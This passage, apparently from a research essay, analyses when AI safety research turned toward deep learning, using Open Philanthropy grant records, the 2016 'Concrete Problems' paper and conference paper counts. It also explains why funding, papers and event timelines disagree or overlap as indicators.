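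The evidence is much stronger for 2016. In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five technical problems about accidents in AI systems. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and argued for grounding it in machine learning research. People who publish a new agenda have a reason to stress how new it is, but other records changed in the same year. MIRI presented a second research agenda, on how to make advanced systems reliable if they turn out to resemble present-day machine learning. Google DeepMind's safety team also dates from 2016. By 31 August, according to a podcast transcript from the Future of Life Institute (2016), Amodei had moved from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to OpenAI.

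The grant to Berkeley that year is more ambiguous because it helped to launch a centre for aligning AI with human values, work that may or may not involve neural networks. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes the grant as Open Philanthropy's largest in the field up to then.

The connection to deep learning became explicit in 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms $2.4 million over four years. Most of the money was for Yoshua Bengio's group, which it considered one of the world's preeminent deep learning laboratories. The funder's page is dated July, while Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* gives May as the award date.

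### AlexNet or AlphaGo

The lags below run from September 2012, when AlexNet's contest results came out, and from March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

| Event | Date | After AlexNet | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant towards the open call | August 2015 | 2 years 11 months | 7 months before |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | 3 years 9 months | 3 months |
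| Amodei at OpenAI | By August 2016 | At most 3 years 11 months | At most 5 months |
| Grant to OpenAI | March 2017 | 4 years 6 months | 1 year |
| Grant to Bengio's laboratory | May 2017 | 4 years 8 months | 1 year 2 months |

Measuring to the latest of these events instead of the earliest adds 21 months to the lag, while measuring from AlexNet instead of AlphaGo adds 42 months. The choice of reference event therefore matters more than the choice of record, at least among the records with dates. A count of forum posts could change that, because people may have been discussing deep learning long before August 2015.

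These are all single events, so none of them shows when most of the field had turned.

AlexNet is a useful starting point for measuring how long the field took to respond to the first strong sign that deep learning worked, while AlphaGo is useful for measuring how quickly people responded once the evidence was hard to ignore.

A short lag after the AlphaGo match doesn't mean the match caused the change. The first grant came seven months before the match. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared three months after it, but its six authors worked at several institutions and had probably started writing before the match.

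Neither event is a good starting point for measuring the delay before the grant to Bengio's laboratory. Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades and didn't need AlexNet as evidence that they were important, but his interest in safety had changed. A forum commenter who discussed the grant recalled that Bengio had been dismissive of safety about three years earlier, and thought that a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017 had made the difference. If this one recollection is right, the grant came a few months after the relevant event. Safety researchers turning to deep learning and deep learning researchers turning to safety are separate shifts that are easy to confuse in a table of first events.

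### Money for old and new approaches at once

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants also went to the older approach. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after $500,000 in 2016. Percy Liang, a machine learning professor at Stanford, received $1,337,600 in 2017 for work on AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University*. That award followed a $25,000 planning grant in March.

The grants to Liang and Bengio add up to $3.74 million, almost exactly what MIRI received. Based on these three grants alone, the funder would seem to have had no preference between machine learning and MIRI's approach. But the funder also gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, and that grant's title doesn't give a research topic. Machine learning received 90% of the money from the four grants if the OpenAI grant counts as machine learning, and 10% if it doesn't.

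MIRI's grant was for general support too, and by then MIRI had a machine learning agenda as well as one on agent foundations. The size of the grant is also a poor guide to what the funder believed. Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and it wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as others. A year later, it increased its funding for this older approach.

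### Agent foundations: 31% or 1%

Alignment foundations is the largest of Kirchner and colleagues' five groups, with 988 of 3,201 grouped items (31%). In the conference tracker, agent foundations accounts for 27 of 2,328 safety papers (1.2%). Silva and Oduro found 37 such papers among 2,182 (1.7%).

The periods barely overlap. Kirchner and colleagues downloaded their forum posts in March 2022, while about 95% of the tracker's safety papers appeared in 2023 or later. Silva and Oduro's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. About six of their 37 papers on agent foundations appeared in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The other 23 appeared between 2021 and 2024, but the published totals don't break them down by year.

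There were 160 safety papers in 2020–2022. If all 23 of those papers came from 2021 and 2022, agent foundations had 29 of the 160, or 18%. If none did, it had six, or 4%. Matching the periods therefore raises the conference share from 1.7% to between 4% and 18%, which explains 2 to 16 percentage points of the original 29-point gap. Definitions and venues must explain most of the rest, although with so few papers chance could account for some of it.

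The definitions differ partly in the number of categories. With five groups, the average group has 20% of the documents, while the average for the tracker's 17 categories is about 6%. Kirchner and colleagues' group also covers conceptual work in general, some of which might have fallen under scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check), multi-agent safety or strategy in the tracker.

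Venues probably matter at least as much. Three-quarters of the posts and papers that Kirchner and colleagues analysed came from the Alignment Forum, where most of the theory appears. They didn't publish new group sizes after adding 4,621 arXiv papers. If none of those papers were about foundations, the foundations group's share would have dropped from 31% to about 13% without anyone leaving the topic.

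Some of the decline in agent foundations is real, but it is a decline in share. The topic fell from 17.6% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but only roughly halved as a proportion of all accepted papers. It looks as if a small group of theorists kept working at a steady rate while far more people took up other kinds of safety research.

A 2026 timeline of 323 events in the field's history gives a similar impression. Foundations and strategy make up 67% of its events for 2005–2013 and 6% for 2024–2026, but the first period contains only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. The timeline records one clear loss, in 2024, when MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. Nobody seems to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' grouping on later forum posts, so it is unclear whether theory has declined there too.

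### Evaluations: much of the money, few of the papers

Evaluations show the opposite pattern. They received 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024 by Barnes's count in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, and about half by Berger's. But dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, make up 55 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers (2.4%) and 11 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 (0.5%).

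Much of this gap comes from comparing dollars with papers. The funder's call for benchmarks of language-model agents paid out $25 million. Four of its grants, to Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University, the Algorithmic Research Group and the Center for Open Science, averaged about $1.6 million. If the other grants were similar, the call funded about 16 projects. Even if each project had produced one safety paper at the tracker's conferences, those 16 papers would be 1.4% of the 1,114 safety papers from 2024 and 2025, so a funder can spend half its technical budget on a topic with little effect on the count of papers.

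One grant shows two more reasons for the gap. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for a benchmark, led by Graham Neubig, of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Longterm Wiki dates the grant to March 2024. In December, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark by Frank Xu, Neubig and colleagues, acknowledged a grant from Open Philanthropy. Its subtitle repeats the call's phrase "consequential real-world tasks", so it is almost certainly the benchmark the grant funded.

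That benchmark would probably not appear in either count of safety papers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a later paper, cites it as part of the 2025 datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, which Silva and Oduro left out. Even if it had been in the main track, a classifier using only the title and abstract might well have put a test of office work under general machine learning. The funder filed it under AI risk because it wanted early warning of systems that could replace people in many professions. The grant and the paper concern the same work but are classified by different criteria.

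Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $2,937,000, nearly 12% of the call's money, for a benchmark of hacking ability. The grant page names Liang, whom Open Philanthropy had funded in 2017, as the leader. Zhang, Perry and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy in *Cybench* (2024), which tests agents on tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. This paper is much easier to recognise as a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it would still add only one to a count of papers.

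A broader category would narrow the gap. Silva and Oduro count 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 91 on evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and 13 on auditing, which together make up 5% of the safety papers in their count. Adding the 422 papers on red-teaming brings the total to 25%. However, Coefficient Giving's benchmarks call excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so including red-teaming would narrow the gap partly by counting work that the call didn't fund.

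Evaluations that appear only in reports explain part of the difference, but the rest is probably real. One funder chose to concentrate on capability benchmarks, while most people who publish safety papers at conferences had other interests and funding sources.

Interpretability has the opposite mismatch. It accounts for 28% of the tracker's safety papers, but the 323-event timeline lists only about $1 million in grants identifiable as interpretability funding. That figure is surely too low, because grant records don't show how much of each collective grant went to interpretability researchers, and they omit AI companies' own spending.

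### What a disagreement can tell an analyst

Records sometimes disagree because they capture the same change at different stages. In the benchmarks case, the funder held its webinar in November 2023 and made the Carnegie Mellon grant in March 2024. A preprint appeared that December, and the conference version followed in 2025. An analyst in June 2024 would have found evaluations prominent in the grants and almost absent from the papers, and should have concluded that benchmark papers would follow.

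If the papers still hadn't appeared two or three years later, the projects might have failed, the results might have been published somewhere the data doesn't cover, or the classifier might have put them in another category. Checking what a few of the grant recipients published would usually show which explanation is right, as it does for *TheAgentCompany*.

Indicators can also disagree because a topic has changed its name or its audience. The 323-event timeline has no events after 2017 for reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people prefer. The timeline's separate arXiv search for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that grew out of reward modelling, rises from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, so the event record alone could wrongly suggest that the topic died. The method had become a standard way to train language models, and most people using it no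 longer thought of it as safety research.

A funder's written views can diverge from its spending. Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI's research in 2016, but a series of grant totals would show only rising support. An analyst who also read the grant pages would learn of the funder's reservations before its spending showed any sign of them.

### When agreement comes from a shared cause

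The paper, the research agendas and the safety teams in the first table all point to 2016, but they are not separate confirmations, because many of them involve the same people. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review applications for the 2015 call, and Paul Christiano led one of the projects that won funding. A year later they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In an Open Philanthropy blog post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisors of the organisation, and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy was most excited to fund.

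The connections continued into 2017. The funder's technical advisors helped to assess Bengio's proposal. Amodei and Christiano also wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with four others. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the 2015 call, became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

The table also counts some things more than once. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a paper, but MIRI described it in a newsletter as a new research agenda, so it could go in either row. According to the same newsletter, the Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy blogs all featured it. An analyst who searched company announcements might record this one paper as three organisations turning to machine learning safety that month.

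The date may still be right, but the evidence for it comes largely from one small, well-connected group. The records are good evidence that this group had turned to machine learning by 2016, and much weaker evidence about everyone else in the field.

A simple formula gives a sense of how much information overlapping indicators lose. If $n$ indicators have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two of those errors is $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

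$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three independent indicators count as three. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only 1.15. Nobody has estimated $\rho$ for AI safety's records, but for the events of 2015 to 2017 it is probably high.

A call for proposals can produce the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a funder pays for 16 projects on a topic, and each project advertises two jobs and publishes one paper. Grants rise first, then job postings by 32, then papers by 16. The three series move in a plausible order and seem to confirm one another. If the funder had chosen a different topic, all three would have risen for that topic instead. The agreement is evidence that the money had an effect, but not that researchers would have become interested without it.

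Analysts can test for this by using grant titles and acknowledgements to identify every grant, job and paper that came from the call, then removing them and recalculating the onset dates. If the shift disappears, one funder was mostly responsible for it.

Open Philanthropy's grants can't directly explain most of the rise in safety papers at conferences. The tracker found the funder in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total. Even if all 120 had appeared in 2024, the worst case for that year's jump, removing them would leave 250 safety papers. That is 2.8% of the papers accepted that year, still nearly double the 1.5% of 2023. The conclusion holds even if the tracker missed some acknowledgements. The grants may have contributed indirectly, for instance by paying for training programmes whose graduates later published with other support.

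Reviews of the field are less independent of the other indicators than they look. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* could serve as a check on the conference counts, but its compilers say they mostly captured work ready to be written up as a paper. It would therefore tend to match a count of papers even if both had missed the same early research. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review, so the review isn't fully independent of the grant records either. Forum posts from people with no grant and no conference paper would be a more independent check, but nobody has counted them for the years before 2018.
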